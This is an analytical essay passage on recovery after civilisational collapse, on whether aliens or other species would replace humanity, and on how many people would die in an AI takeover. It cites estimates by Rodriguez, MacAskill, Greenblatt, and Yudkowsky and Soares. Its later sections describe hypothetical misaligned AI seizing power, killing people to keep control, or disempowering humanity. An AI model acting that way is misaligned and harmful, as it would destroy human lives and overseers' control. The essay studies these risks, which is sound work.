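A few hundred people can continue a species, but industry such as steelmaking needs more, possibly far more. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of interviews, the writer Zach Weinersmith says the lowest estimate he found for a self-sufficient settlement on Mars was 100,000 people, and that assumed great advances in robotics. Survivors on Earth would have air, soil and scrap metal, so they would need fewer people, though probably still many more than a few hundred.

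The population could grow back quickly by historical standards. At 2.2% a year, the fastest the world population has ever grown, it would increase tenfold in about a century. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that a tenfold increase would take about 240 years at the slower rate of early farming societies. Starting from 800,000 people, the population would reach eight billion in a little over 400 years at the faster rate, or a little under 1,000 at the slower one.

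Rodriguez discussed the recovery of industry in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, written in 2019 and 2020 and published in 2022. She assumed the worst plausible case short of extinction, in which people lose farming as well as industry. She expects farming to return quickly wherever the climate allows, because it arose independently in several parts of the world within about 5,000 years, soon after the climate became stable.

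An industrial revolution has happened only once, so we can't be sure how likely one is. Some historians think that ancient Rome or China under the Song dynasty came close and were unlucky. Others think that Britain in the 18th century had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention. Rodriguez guesses that another industrial revolution would come about 10,000 years after the return of farming if Britain's timing was typical, and about 90,000 years after it if Britain was very lucky.

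The survivors' descendants would have advantages their ancestors lacked. They would know that engines and vaccines are possible, and they would have books, scrap metal and working machines to copy. The first precise metal screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but the descendants could use a scavenged one to cut many more. Rodriguez estimates that these advantages would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on her pessimistic assumptions. But people don't always learn how to make things from old examples. Roman concrete stood all over Europe, yet on her account nobody made proper use of the material again until about 1800.

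Rodriguez turns these recovery times into a probability by estimating the chance that a natural disaster would destroy humanity first. If the yearly chance of natural extinction is h and recovery takes T years, the chance of surviving long enough to recover is roughly e^(−hT). Humans and their close relatives have existed for so long that h is probably below 1 in 870,000, and she concludes that the chance of recovery is between 97% and 99.99%. If she uses only the history of *Homo sapiens*, h could be as high as 1 in 14,000, and the bottom of her pessimistic range falls to 32%.

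Both figures are too optimistic as estimates of i, because the calculation assumes that industry will eventually return. It leaves out the possibility that society stays poor permanently, perhaps because farms never produce enough to free people for other work, or because people blame technology for the war and ban it. Rodriguez lists both possibilities among the ways she might be wrong.

By the time she published the draft, she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than when she wrote it, mainly because of climate change, though she gave no new figure. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years, so humanity could be stuck for millennia. She also warned that parts of the draft were probably substantially wrong.

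Coal is the other common worry, since the industrial revolution ran on it and people have already burned much of what was easiest to reach. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the chance of recovery at about 95% if survivors had easily mined coal and about 90% without it. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a book on how survivors might rebuild, thought an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at the least. Haydn Belfield was more optimistic when commenting on Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video about MacAskill's chapter on collapse. He said his own research had found that extinction after a collapse was unlikely, as was a collapse without recovery.

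The 0.9 in the worked case comes from MacAskill's 90%, which is a judgement, not a calculation. It matters more than any other part of the argument for survival and rebuilding. Reasonable people could put it anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.99, which would give a recovery factor between 0.66 and 0.93.

### Collapsing more than once

A rebuilt civilisation could collapse again, and each round would use up more coal, oil, uranium and phosphate rock. The possibility of repeated collapses lowers the recovery factor only if later rounds go worse than earlier ones.

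Suppose that every industrial civilisation has a 60% chance of reaching lasting safety, a 20% chance of permanent ruin and a 20% chance of a collapse, and that humanity recovers from 90% of collapses. Let P be the chance that an industrial civilisation, or one that follows it, reaches safety in the end. Then

P = 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 × P

which gives P ≈ 0.73. Just after a collapse the chance is 0.9 × P, or about 0.66. The ratio of the two is 0.9, the same as if there could be only one collapse. Our own civilisation also risks collapsing several times, so that danger is already part of the future that the scale sets at 1.

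If recovery becomes harder after each collapse, the ratio falls slightly. It is 0.86 if the chances of recovery after successive collapses are 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, and zero after that. The first few recovery chances matter most because few civilisations would reach a fifth collapse.

The loss is much larger if scarce resources make a rebuilt civilisation less likely to reach safety. A society without cheap energy might regain the ability to engineer diseases centuries before it had the resources to protect itself. Suppose the rebuilt civilisation's chance of reaching safety is 40% instead of 60%, and that it gets no further chances. The recovery factor then drops to 0.54, even though the chance of restoring industry is still 90%.

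Fuller models divide history into more stages, such as preindustrial, industrial and settled on several planets, and let people enter their own estimates of the chances of moving between them. One illustrative set of inputs gives today's civilisation a 52% chance of eventually reaching the stars. The chance is 27% after a collapse to early industry and 23% after a collapse to preindustrial life, which correspond to recovery factors of 0.52 and 0.44. The inputs are guesses, and such models are mainly useful for showing people which of their guesses most affect the result.

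David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a disaster, and his colleagues used a survey instead. At a 2018 conference in San Francisco, they gave a talk on catastrophes that disable all industry, then asked the audience how much each would reduce humanity's long-term potential. They asked for one answer with present preparations and another if somebody spent about $30 million preparing. Many in the audience knew the subject, but they had just heard a talk by people who work on the problem, and nobody can check such answers against experience.

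Figures that Denkenberger published in 2022 imply that losing a tenth of the world's food production would reduce the value of the future by 12%, nearly as much as the collapse in the worked case would. Civilisation would almost certainly survive such a shortage, so the loss would have to come mainly from lasting damage to politics and values.

### Values after a collapse

MacAskill and the philosopher Nick Beckstead both expect a rebuilt world to have worse values than ours. A war might destroy many of today's democracies. The world is also unusually democratic by historical standards, so a world rebuilt from a low point would probably be less so. MacAskill also thinks survivors of a catastrophe would be less trusting, less cooperative and less open to new moral ideas. Denkenberger's group adds that harsh conditions could favour stable but repressive societies, especially where a few people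 controlled the old technology. Some writers also think a catastrophe would make futures of vast suffering more likely, which would lower v further.

Each argument has reasonable replies. Australia and New Zealand, both democracies, are among the places most likely to escape the worst of a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. Democracy also seems to have begun independently in about four of 74 listed civilisations, namely Greece, India, the Iroquois and the Tlaxcalans of Mexico. This count is rough because a language model did most of the classifying. Four in 74 is rare, but if a collapse left dozens of separate societies, at least one might develop democracy again. Industrial societies might also become democratic whatever their earlier history.

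People usually behave well after disasters. Sociologists have found that looting and fights over supplies are rare after hurricanes and tsunamis. Wiblin and Harris discuss Hiroshima, where trains were running again about two days after the bomb and a bank whose staff had all died reopened within days. But Hiroshima could draw on help from the rest of Japan, while survivors of a global collapse would have no outside help.

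Survivors' behaviour in the first years may have little effect on v. A brutal century destroys little long-term value if it ends before anyone can make its institutions permanent. After a full collapse, humanity would probably not regain the ability to do that for hundreds or thousands of years, and by then the survivors' fear and distrust would have faded. So v would depend on whether our present values are better than those that history tends to produce.

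Estimates of v can easily be overconfident. If a civilisation like ours can expect only a tenth of the value of the best feasible future, as MacAskill supposes, then v would be 0.9 if a rebuilt civilisation reached 9% and 1.1 if it reached 11%. I can't see what evidence would distinguish these cases. A v of 0.95 gives some weight to the arguments that values would get worse, but the plausible range includes 1.

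### What a war would do to the development of AI

The values that prevail soon after the war matter much more if civilisation survives and builds advanced AI within a few decades. A war between Russia and NATO could ruin both economies and the supply of advanced chips, and leave China as the leading power while AI was still developing. Some people fear that this would let one party, or one dictator, impose its values on the world permanently. If a war raised the chance of that by ten percentage points, and such a future were worth half as much as the expected one, the expected loss would be 5% of long-term value. On most estimates of s, this is far more than the expected loss from extinction.

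Both inputs are invented, because there is little published research on either. We don't know how likely a permanent dictatorship is, or how much worse the future would be if AI came from an autocracy. War is also only one route to this outcome, since a dictator could take control of the first powerful AI systems in peacetime.

The race to build AI might start a nuclear war. A country that feared falling permanently behind could attack its rival's data centres, and the conflict could escalate. A net-risk calculation has to include such a war among the risks of developing AI, even if AI would make other wars less likely.

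A global collapse would instead delay AI by centuries or longer, and the rebuilt society would then face the same danger. The delay could help, because people would know from surviving records that such machines are possible and why their ancestors feared them. They would have a long time to think about the problem before they had the computers to build AI, and the memory of one catastrophe might make them more careful about causing another.

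Delay could harm them because today's safety research would be lost, along with the people who understand it. A divided and distrustful world might also race harder than ours to build advanced AI, particularly if people learned from old records how much power the winner would gain. The new society would probably regain nuclear weapons and engineered diseases well before it developed advanced AI. If it lived with them for 200 years, with a 5% risk of permanent ruin per century, that alone would lower d by about a tenth.

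The effect of delay depends heavily on how dangerous AI is now. If p is the chance of an AI takeover without the war and q is the chance after rebuilding, then d = (1 − q)/(1 − p), assuming that a takeover leaves nothing of value and that nothing else affects d. The table applies this formula to the worked case, with the other three parts unchanged.

| Takeover risk without the war | Takeover risk after rebuilding | d | Recovery factor |
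|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 25% | 1.50 | 1.27 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.68 |

If the present risk is 10%, a rebuilt society that eliminated it would raise the recovery factor only to 0.94, so the war would reduce long-term value whatever happened later. But if the present risk is 50% and a rebuilt society would halve it, the factor is greater than 1, and a war that killed billions of people would count as increasing long-term value.

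Few people would accept that conclusion, and there are good reasons not to. The long-term value scale gives almost no weight to the billions of deaths, and nobody has evidence that a rebuilt society would handle AI twice as safely as ours. Even on these assumptions, the benefit comes entirely from delaying AI and handling it more carefully, and the collapse itself only reduces that benefit. A peaceful pause that halved the risk from 50% to 25% would kill nobody and would raise the value of the future by 50%, compared with 27% for the war.

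## What follows human extinction if no successor is left

After human extinction, another species on Earth might eventually build a civilisation, or aliens might settle the stars that humans would have reached. Scoring extinction at zero assumes that the future would stay empty. If others used those resources instead, the loss would be only the difference in value between what humanity would have done with them and what its replacements did.

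In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill roughly estimates the chance that another civilisation would replace ours. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would rebuild civilisation while the Earth was still habitable. If none did, or if all life on Earth died, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%. If we take both figures as 50%, there is a 25% chance that our part of the universe stays empty. If the replacements were as good as humanity on average, preventing extinction would then be worth about 75% less than if nothing would replace us.

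The cause of extinction matters because it determines what is left. *Not all x-risk is the same*, a forum post, sorts catastrophes by what survives them. An engineered disease might kill every human but leave whales, apes and crows unharmed. A worse disaster might end all complex life on Earth but have no effect on aliens. An AI that killed everyone and then expanded into space might leave neither the Earth nor the stars for anyone else.

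The table shows the share of long-term value lost in each case, using MacAskill's figures. The columns differ in how good the replacements are assumed to be.

| | As good as humanity | Half as good | Worthless | As bad as humanity is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction that spares other mammals | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Extinction that ends all complex life | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Expanding AI that creates nothing of value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

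### Another species on Earth

There is probably enough time for another intelligent species to evolve. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, cite models in which land plants die out in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, from heat or a lack of carbon dioxide. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) assumes about a billion years and notes that humans evolved only 400 million years after the first insects and bony fish. The forum post leaves more room for doubt, because it estimates only about 500 million years before the brightening Sun makes the Earth much less habitable.

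Time alone doesn't produce intelligence, however. Dinosaurs appeared about 250 million years ago, and if the asteroid hadn't hit, they might still dominate the Earth without having developed any technology. Human evolution is weak evidence of how likely intelligence is to evolve, because any species that can ask the question must live on a planet where it did.

The physicist Brandon Carter found a less direct clue in 1983. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of roughly ten billion years, although evolution seems unrelated to the Sun's fuel supply. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should expect to live on a younger Earth. If it usually took far longer, most planets would never produce it, and the few that did would tend to produce it late. Carter preferred the second explanation and concluded that our ancestors had passed one or two *hard steps*, changes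 that would normally take longer than a planet has.

Later writers have proposed more, and according to Mills and colleagues the most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. A disease that killed only humans would leave the results of the first four in place, so the chance of another technological species evolving depends on how hard it is to get from animals to one. The chance of this happening again within a billion years is about 86% if it takes 500 million years on average, and about 5% if it takes 20 billion.

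The evolution of whales and dolphins gives some reason for optimism that another intelligent species could evolve after humans. On a scale that compares brain size with body size, their score rose from 0.5 to 2.1 about 35 million years ago, and some later reached 4 or 5, while humans score 7. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris cites crows, dolphins and octopuses as evidence that evolution tends towards intelligence. *Children of time* argues that the chance of a technological species has been rising as animals have diversified, and concludes that humans are probably the first on Earth but "unlikely to be the last".

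But a species needs more than a large brain to develop a civilisation. It also needs a way to build up knowledge over generations, and it is hard to imagine an underwater species keeping written records. Big Think quotes Ord as saying that intelligence evolving again after human extinction is "a much smaller chance than people imagine".

Mills and colleagues suggest that, contrary to Carter's theory, there were no hard steps on the way to humans. In their account, each evolutionary change had to wait until the Earth's environment could support it, and humans appeared soon after conditions allowed. A change that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out. They don't claim to have disproved Carter's theory. If they are right, a second intelligent species is fairly likely to evolve for as long as the right conditions last.

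The absence of visible aliens suggests that some step toward a civilization we could detect is hard, but that step could be the origin of life, which would not need to happen again on Earth.

Even if another civilisation took 100 million years to arise, it could still reach almost as much of space as we could. Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, notes that the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so a civilisation that arose ten billion years from now could reach only 15% of the space that we could. That is a loss of about 2% for every 100 million years of delay.

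Whether the new species would have good values is harder to judge. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that descendants of bonobos might be kinder than we are, and descendants of chimpanzees or killer whales less kind. It thinks a random species would probably be less compassionate, because humans value compassion unusually highly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, also suspect that other animals, aliens or uncontrolled AI would do worse than humanity's descendants. People may be biased towards their own kind, but humans do have an advantage if the standard is human values.

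### Aliens who expand

The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues developed the best-known model of expanding aliens. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. If intelligent life requires n hard steps, the chance that a planet has completed them by time T grows in proportion to Tⁿ. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Some small stars will last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so if their planets are habitable, almost all intelligent life should appear around them in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

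Their explanation is that civilisations have a deadline for arising. If some civilisations expand and fill the universe, no independent civilisation can arise later in the space they have taken, so anyone who sees an empty sky must have arrived early.

In the model, expanding civilisations appear at random places, with a probability that rises as a power of time. Each spreads in every direction at the same speed, visibly changes the space it occupies, and stops only when it meets another. The model needs three numbers:

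- **The power of time.** Hard steps should be about evenly spaced, and the time left after the last one should be about as long as the gaps between them. The Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, and 5.4/(n + 1) = 1.1 gives about four steps. Life appeared after only 0.4 billion years, which gives about 12. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle value.
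- **How often expanding civilisations appear.** They assume that today is a typical date for one to begin.
- **The speed of expansion.** Slow expansion would leave huge alien regions visible in our sky. Aliens moving at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after their light did, so few observers would ever see them coming. We see none, which suggests that they travel at more than half the speed of light.

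On these assumptions, expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. If humanity disappeared, its neighbours would keep expanding until they met each other, and would eventually take nearly all the space that humanity would have had.

Finnveden's simulation gives a lower figure. A civilisation from Earth would be the first to reach only about 5% of the space within its range. Without it, aliens would eventually settle 64% of that share, and 36% would stay empty. Changing the assumptions moves the aliens' part between about 50% and 80%. If aliens produce a times as much value as humanity would in the same space, and no other species evolves on Earth, extinction loses

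1 − 0.64a

The loss is 0.36 if aliens are as good as humanity, 0.68 if they are half as good, and 1.64 if they are as bad as humanity is good.

A war whose survivors never rebuilt would also leave space for aliens. In the earlier example of a collapse that destroys about 15% of long-term value, most of the loss came from the chance that industry never returns. If aliens were as good as humans and took 64% of the unused space, the loss would fall to about 8%.

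### Why an expanding AI could be worse than a nuclear war that kills everyone

An AI that took over and expanded would use the resources humanity would have used, and it could keep aliens out. If it created nothing of value, the loss would be 1, compared with 0.36 for extinction by nuclear war, assuming equally good aliens. The takeover would then be nearly three times as bad, even if both killed everyone on Earth. On these figures, AI would have to remove nearly three percentage points of extinction risk to make up for each point of takeover risk it added.

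The argument depends on four premises. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* states two of them: that other civilisations would claim most of the resources if humanity didn't, and that they would produce about as much value. The other two are that the AI expands and shuts others out, and that its own civilisation is worth little. On Finnveden's figures, a takeover is worse than extinction if the AI civilisation's value is below 0.64a, where a is the value of an alien civilisation and ours is worth 1. An AI civilisation half as good as ours would therefore be worse than extinction if alien civilisations were as good as ours, but better than extinction if they were also half as good as ours.

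The premise that the AI would shut aliens out is doubtful. According to the forum post on catastrophes, an AI that destroyed humanity need not be hostile to aliens. It might trade with them, or stay on Earth and leave the rest of space alone. Aliens might also be cruel. If they were as bad as humanity is good, an AI that kept them out and created nothing would be better than an extinction that let them in.

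### Whether the aliens are there

The most serious doubt is whether any aliens are within reach. Finnveden's 64% relies on the self-indication assumption, which treats our existence as evidence that observers like us are common. The observable universe contains about 10²² stars. If one star in 10¹⁰ produced a civilisation, there would be a trillion civilisations, and some would almost certainly have reached us. If the rate were one in 10²⁰, there would be about 100, and we might not have met any yet. If it were one in 10³⁰, we would almost certainly be alone. The self-indication assumption favours one in 10²⁰ over one in 10³⁰ by ten billion to one, because the higher rate implies ten billion times as many civilisations like ours.

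The rival *self-sampling assumption* treats us as a random draw from the observers who actually exist. Unlike self-indication, it does not favour universes with more observers. Cook tested both assumptions in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. Under self-indication, there are almost certainly many expanding civilisations in the part of the universe we could affect. Under one common version of self-sampling, the chance that there are none is about 85%. Hanson and colleagues had implicitly used that version and reached the opposite conclusion. Cook's result depends heavily on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they certainly can, there probably are expanding civilisations in that region.

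If there is an 85% chance that there are no aliens, other civilisations could make up for at most 15% of the loss from extinction. A valueless AI would then be at most about 1.2 times as bad as extinction, instead of nearly three times as bad. Someone who gives the two assumptions equal weight should expect aliens to take at most about 40% of the space, which makes the AI up to 1.7 times as bad as extinction.

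*Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* finds that the answer also depends on how people think about their decisions. For people who think they are also choosing for exact copies of themselves elsewhere in the universe, its best estimate is that other civilisations would claim 84% of the resources. Worlds with more civilisations contain more of these copies, so those worlds count for more. For people who consider only what their own actions cause, the paper finds that aliens would probably not claim most of the resources. The 84% therefore reflects which possible worlds should matter most in a decision, so it can't be used as a plain forecast.

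The lack of visible alien civilisations is also weaker evidence that none exist than it seems. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without changing how galaxies look, so astronomers could miss them. Expanding civilisations could also be extremely rare and still take all the resources. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) calculates that one such civilisation per 240,000 galaxies, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, would have been enough to fill half the universe by now. If nobody can travel between galaxies, aliens can't replace us on that scale, but an AI from Earth couldn't take other galaxies' resources either.

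### Who occupies the future

MacAskill argues that others might replace humans, so extinction mainly changes who occupies our part of the universe, and only partly whether anyone does. He is replying to people who think that only extinction has lasting effects.

Someone who couldn't predict which civilisation would be better should therefore expect a long-run loss of about 0.25 from an extinction that spared other mammals, and none from a takeover that left a growing AI civilisation. That reverses the ranking in the argument about valueless AI. To rank takeover as worse, people have to judge that an AI civilisation would be worse than the likely alternatives. MacAskill expects most readers to make that judgement, but he sees no strong reason to make it while refusing to judge whether a US-dominated future would be better than a China-dominated one. One possible reason is that human futures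 resemble each other more than they resemble a future run by AI, but he thinks human futures would still differ dramatically in value.

MacAskill also expects some of those differences to last. Leaders who could secure their power for ten years might use that time to secure it for another 20, then another 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Advanced technology could let them live indefinitely and choose the values of the people or machines that came after them. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. That estimate is a personal judgement, but the inconsistency he identifies doesn't depend on it.

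## How many people would die in an AI takeover

The argument that a valueless AI could be nearly three times as bad as a nuclear war was based on a scenario in which both killed everyone on Earth. A takeover might kill far fewer people, whatever its effect on the long-term future.

People use the word "doom" both for mass death and for the loss of humanity's future. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported well-known warnings about three different events. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, thinks the chance of human extinction within a decade is over 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expects humanity to lose control permanently if someone builds superintelligence without better alignment, in which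 case "most people could die". In *Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025), about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

Converting between estimates of extinction risk and takeover risk requires an estimate of how often an AI takeover would kill everyone. If a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, a 10% chance of extinction from AI takeover implies a 40% chance of takeover. If nearly all of them do, it implies a chance of takeover only slightly more than 10%.

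### Three causes of death

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to estimate how many people would die in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He warns that the notes are speculative and took little effort, but they give a number for each step of the estimate. He starts from three reasons why people might die.

The AI might kill people in order to seize power or keep it. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) points out that humanity, having built one superintelligence, could build another, and that killing people may be easier than watching them forever. A weaker AI has more reason to kill because it is less sure of winning. Failed attempts could also kill many people, and if there are several rival AIs, it is more likely that at least one would gain from mass killing. But an AI might need human allies for a while. Human coups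 usually kill only a small share of the population, although coup leaders generally want a population to govern, and an AI with enough robots might not.

An AI could kill people through industrial expansion without being hostile to them. If it kept building factories and computers, it might boil the oceans, take the Earth apart for materials or block out the Sun. Christiano, replying to Soares, thought pollution and heat from rapid industrial growth were a much more plausible cause of death than the loss of sunlight.

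The AI might also have goals that concern humans directly. People feature heavily in training data, so an AI could end up with strange goals about them, and might kill them or alter them beyond recognition. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive.

Killing most people is easier than killing everyone. A Scientific American article started from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and scattered for AI to wipe out. Rodriguez's work on collapse suggested that the same facts make extinction by nuclear war unlikely. But AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic* stresses that an AI in control would keep reshaping the world for its own purposes after its first attack. Survivors on a remote island could outlast a nuclear winter, but they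 could not survive if the AI's industry eventually made the whole planet uninhabitable.

### Why slight concern might be enough

Greenblatt expects that an AI's industrial expansion would kill everyone if the AI held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive. But he argues that even a very weak reason could be enough to save them, because saving them would require so little of the AI. It could expand until it was able to build shelters, pause to move people into them, and then carry on. He thinks this would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

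If delay loses about 2% of reachable space every 100 million years, as given earlier, a one-year delay would lose about one part in five billion. In a reply to Soares, Christiano estimated that sparing humanity would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. He added that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more on all sorts of goals, including helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in.

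The ways of keeping people alive that use the fewest resources may not be the ones they would choose. Keeping people in shelters would use fewer resources than preserving the Earth, and keeping them only as *uploads*, which are working digital copies of their brains, might use fewer still.

An AI might care slightly about people because some regard for them survived its training. It might also expect others who cared about humans, such as aliens it met later, to reward it for sparing people. A stranger possibility is *acausal trade*, in which beings that can never communicate still cooperate because each can predict how the other would act. Greenblatt gives somewhat more weight to trade of one kind or another than to kindness.

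An AI's slight concern for people would not stop it from killing them to win power. It might not protect them during industrial expansion either, because an impatient AI might regard even a month's delay to spare them as a serious loss. Greenblatt notes that takeovers by impatient AIs are less likely, since such an AI would have less to gain from a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

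Competition is a more serious problem. AIs as a group would lose almost nothing from a few days' delay, but if several are racing for territory, one that stops to build shelters for humans may lose much of its share. Christiano considered conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The AIs could avoid this problem by agreeing to share the loss, if they could trust one another.

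An AI might also care slightly about people but never act to save them. Human organisations are bad at pursuing very small goals unrelated to their main work, even when those goals require few resources. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion would probably do better, but he isn't sure.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have at least slight concern for human survival at about 85%, and the chance that something would stop slight concern from working at about 20%. The chance that it exists and is enough is therefore

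0.85 × 0.8 = 68%

He raises this to about 75%, because some AIs might care a good deal about people and others might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The table lists this with his figures for the other causes, all of which are conditional on a takeover.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
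|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die in expectation |
| Seizing or keeping power, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation |
| Goals that concern humans | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

Together these give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects all the causes combined to kill about 35% of people, which adds 26% of humanity to the expected toll. The total is about half of everyone alive, or four billion people. That is an average over very different outcomes, including some where almost nobody dies.

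The earlier comparison assumed, for illustration, that a takeover would kill a tenth of humanity, so it looked much less bad than a war that killed half. With Greenblatt's figure instead, the two cause the same number of expected deaths and, if the victims are of average age, the same expected loss of life-years.

His numbers depend on his definitions. He counts people as dead if the AI changes them, without their informed consent, into someone extremely different, or uploads them when they would object even on reflection. He counts the outcome as extinction if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years, but not if people make an informed choice to die out or become something else. He has said he imagines most of the deaths coming within a few years.

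The estimate depends most on the 85% chance that the AI would have at least slight concern for people. One reader accepted the outline of the argument but put that chance at 10 to 15% at most. At 15%, slight concern would save people from industrial expansion in only 12% of takeovers, and most of humanity would probably die in the rest. Another commenter, who thinks a misaligned AI might behave erratically, put the expected death toll at about 89% of humanity. In a comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt first put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about one in three, then revised his view and gave a 20% chance that more than 99% of people would die.

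*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) provides a rough historical check by comparing advanced AI with earlier cases in which one group gained power over others, such as the spread of humans among other animals, and with past inventions and known threats. Depending on how these cases were combined, the average chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 was between 0.03% and 4%, while the average share of humanity's resources that AI would control was between 16% and 26%. These figures can't be divided to get a death toll, because a share of resources is not a probability of takeover. Still, the comparison suggests that domination is more common than extermination. Humans have taken over much of the world's land without killing off most other species, though they wiped out many of the largest animals. An AI with far more advanced technology might change the planet much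 more thoroughly than humans have.

### The case that everyone would die

Soares and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expect far more deaths. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would wipe out humanity. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction that Yudkowsky and Soares helped write, also calls extinction the expected outcome.

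Yudkowsky and Soares accept that keeping people alive would take little of a powerful AI's energy. A human body needs about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a tiny amount for an AI that can harvest the energy of stars. But in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, published on the book's website, they argue that the AI would spare this energy only if it valued the result more than anything else it could do with 800 gigawatts. They note that most people could easily feed sugar to the nearest anthill, but almost nobody does.

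This exposes an ambiguity in "slight concern". Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents may buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, but prefer gaining another galaxy to keeping humans alive. A billionth of the reachable universe may be an entire galaxy, which is a lot to give up for a weak preference.

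Greenblatt uses "slight concern" in a stronger sense, meaning that the AI would be willing to give up around a billionth of its resources, however much those resources could buy. Many people have this kind of concern. They wouldn't kill the inhabitants of an alien planet to gain an extra galaxy, even if they cared a lot about what they could do with it. Nobody knows whether AI systems would have it too. Humans are only one example, and evolution shaped them in ways it didn't shape AI systems.

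The other objection is that an AI might care about something close to people rather than people as they are. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human efforts to protect nature. Even keen conservationists might remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they had the technology, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise edit people to suit its other preferences. If it wanted "free people getting what they want", it might grant every wish, including the first one for humanity's destruction. An AI might also govern forever by the values of the 2020s, or count nematode worms as people and build a paradise for them.

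If the AI valued humans only for something they produced, the people now alive would probably be an inefficient way to get it. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* gives the example of chickens. Farmers who wanted cheap eggs and meat kept the birds in terrible conditions and bred them for rapid growth, until some could no longer walk. An AI that liked humans for their symmetry or curiosity could breed or build more suitable humans and store them using few resources.

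Part of this disagreement is over what counts as survival. Soares does not count being replaced by an improved copy of humanity as survival. But Greenblatt also counts drastic changes made without consent as deaths, so definitions can't explain the whole gap between his 25% and near-certain extinction. He thinks respecting the wishes of existing beings is a fairly natural form for an AI's concern to take, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a very narrow target.

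Yudkowsky and Soares's examples are better evidence that life under an AI would go badly than that everyone would die. People ruled forever by the values of the 2020s, or confined to one small habitable world, would have lost a great deal but would still be alive. The argument for extinction also depends on their claim that an AI is unlikely to have even a distorted concern for people. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call extinction overwhelmingly more likely than survival, but say that their book's title doesn't express complete certainty. They compare the title to shouting "you'll die" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might just manage to save the friend.

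### Surviving without power

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats a takeover as a catastrophe because it could cause human extinction, because humanity would lose control of its future, and because disenfranchised people might no longer be able to lead flourishing lives. Survivors would depend on the AI for food, shelter and medicine, and perhaps for permission to have children. They would be unable to refuse if it moved them, separated them or changed the rules they lived by, and some might suffer fates worse than death.

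A generous AI might keep humans as comfortable as the pandas in the earlier example. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. But many people also value governing themselves, which kind treatment doesn't restore. In one long tradition of political thought, a slave with a gentle master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time.

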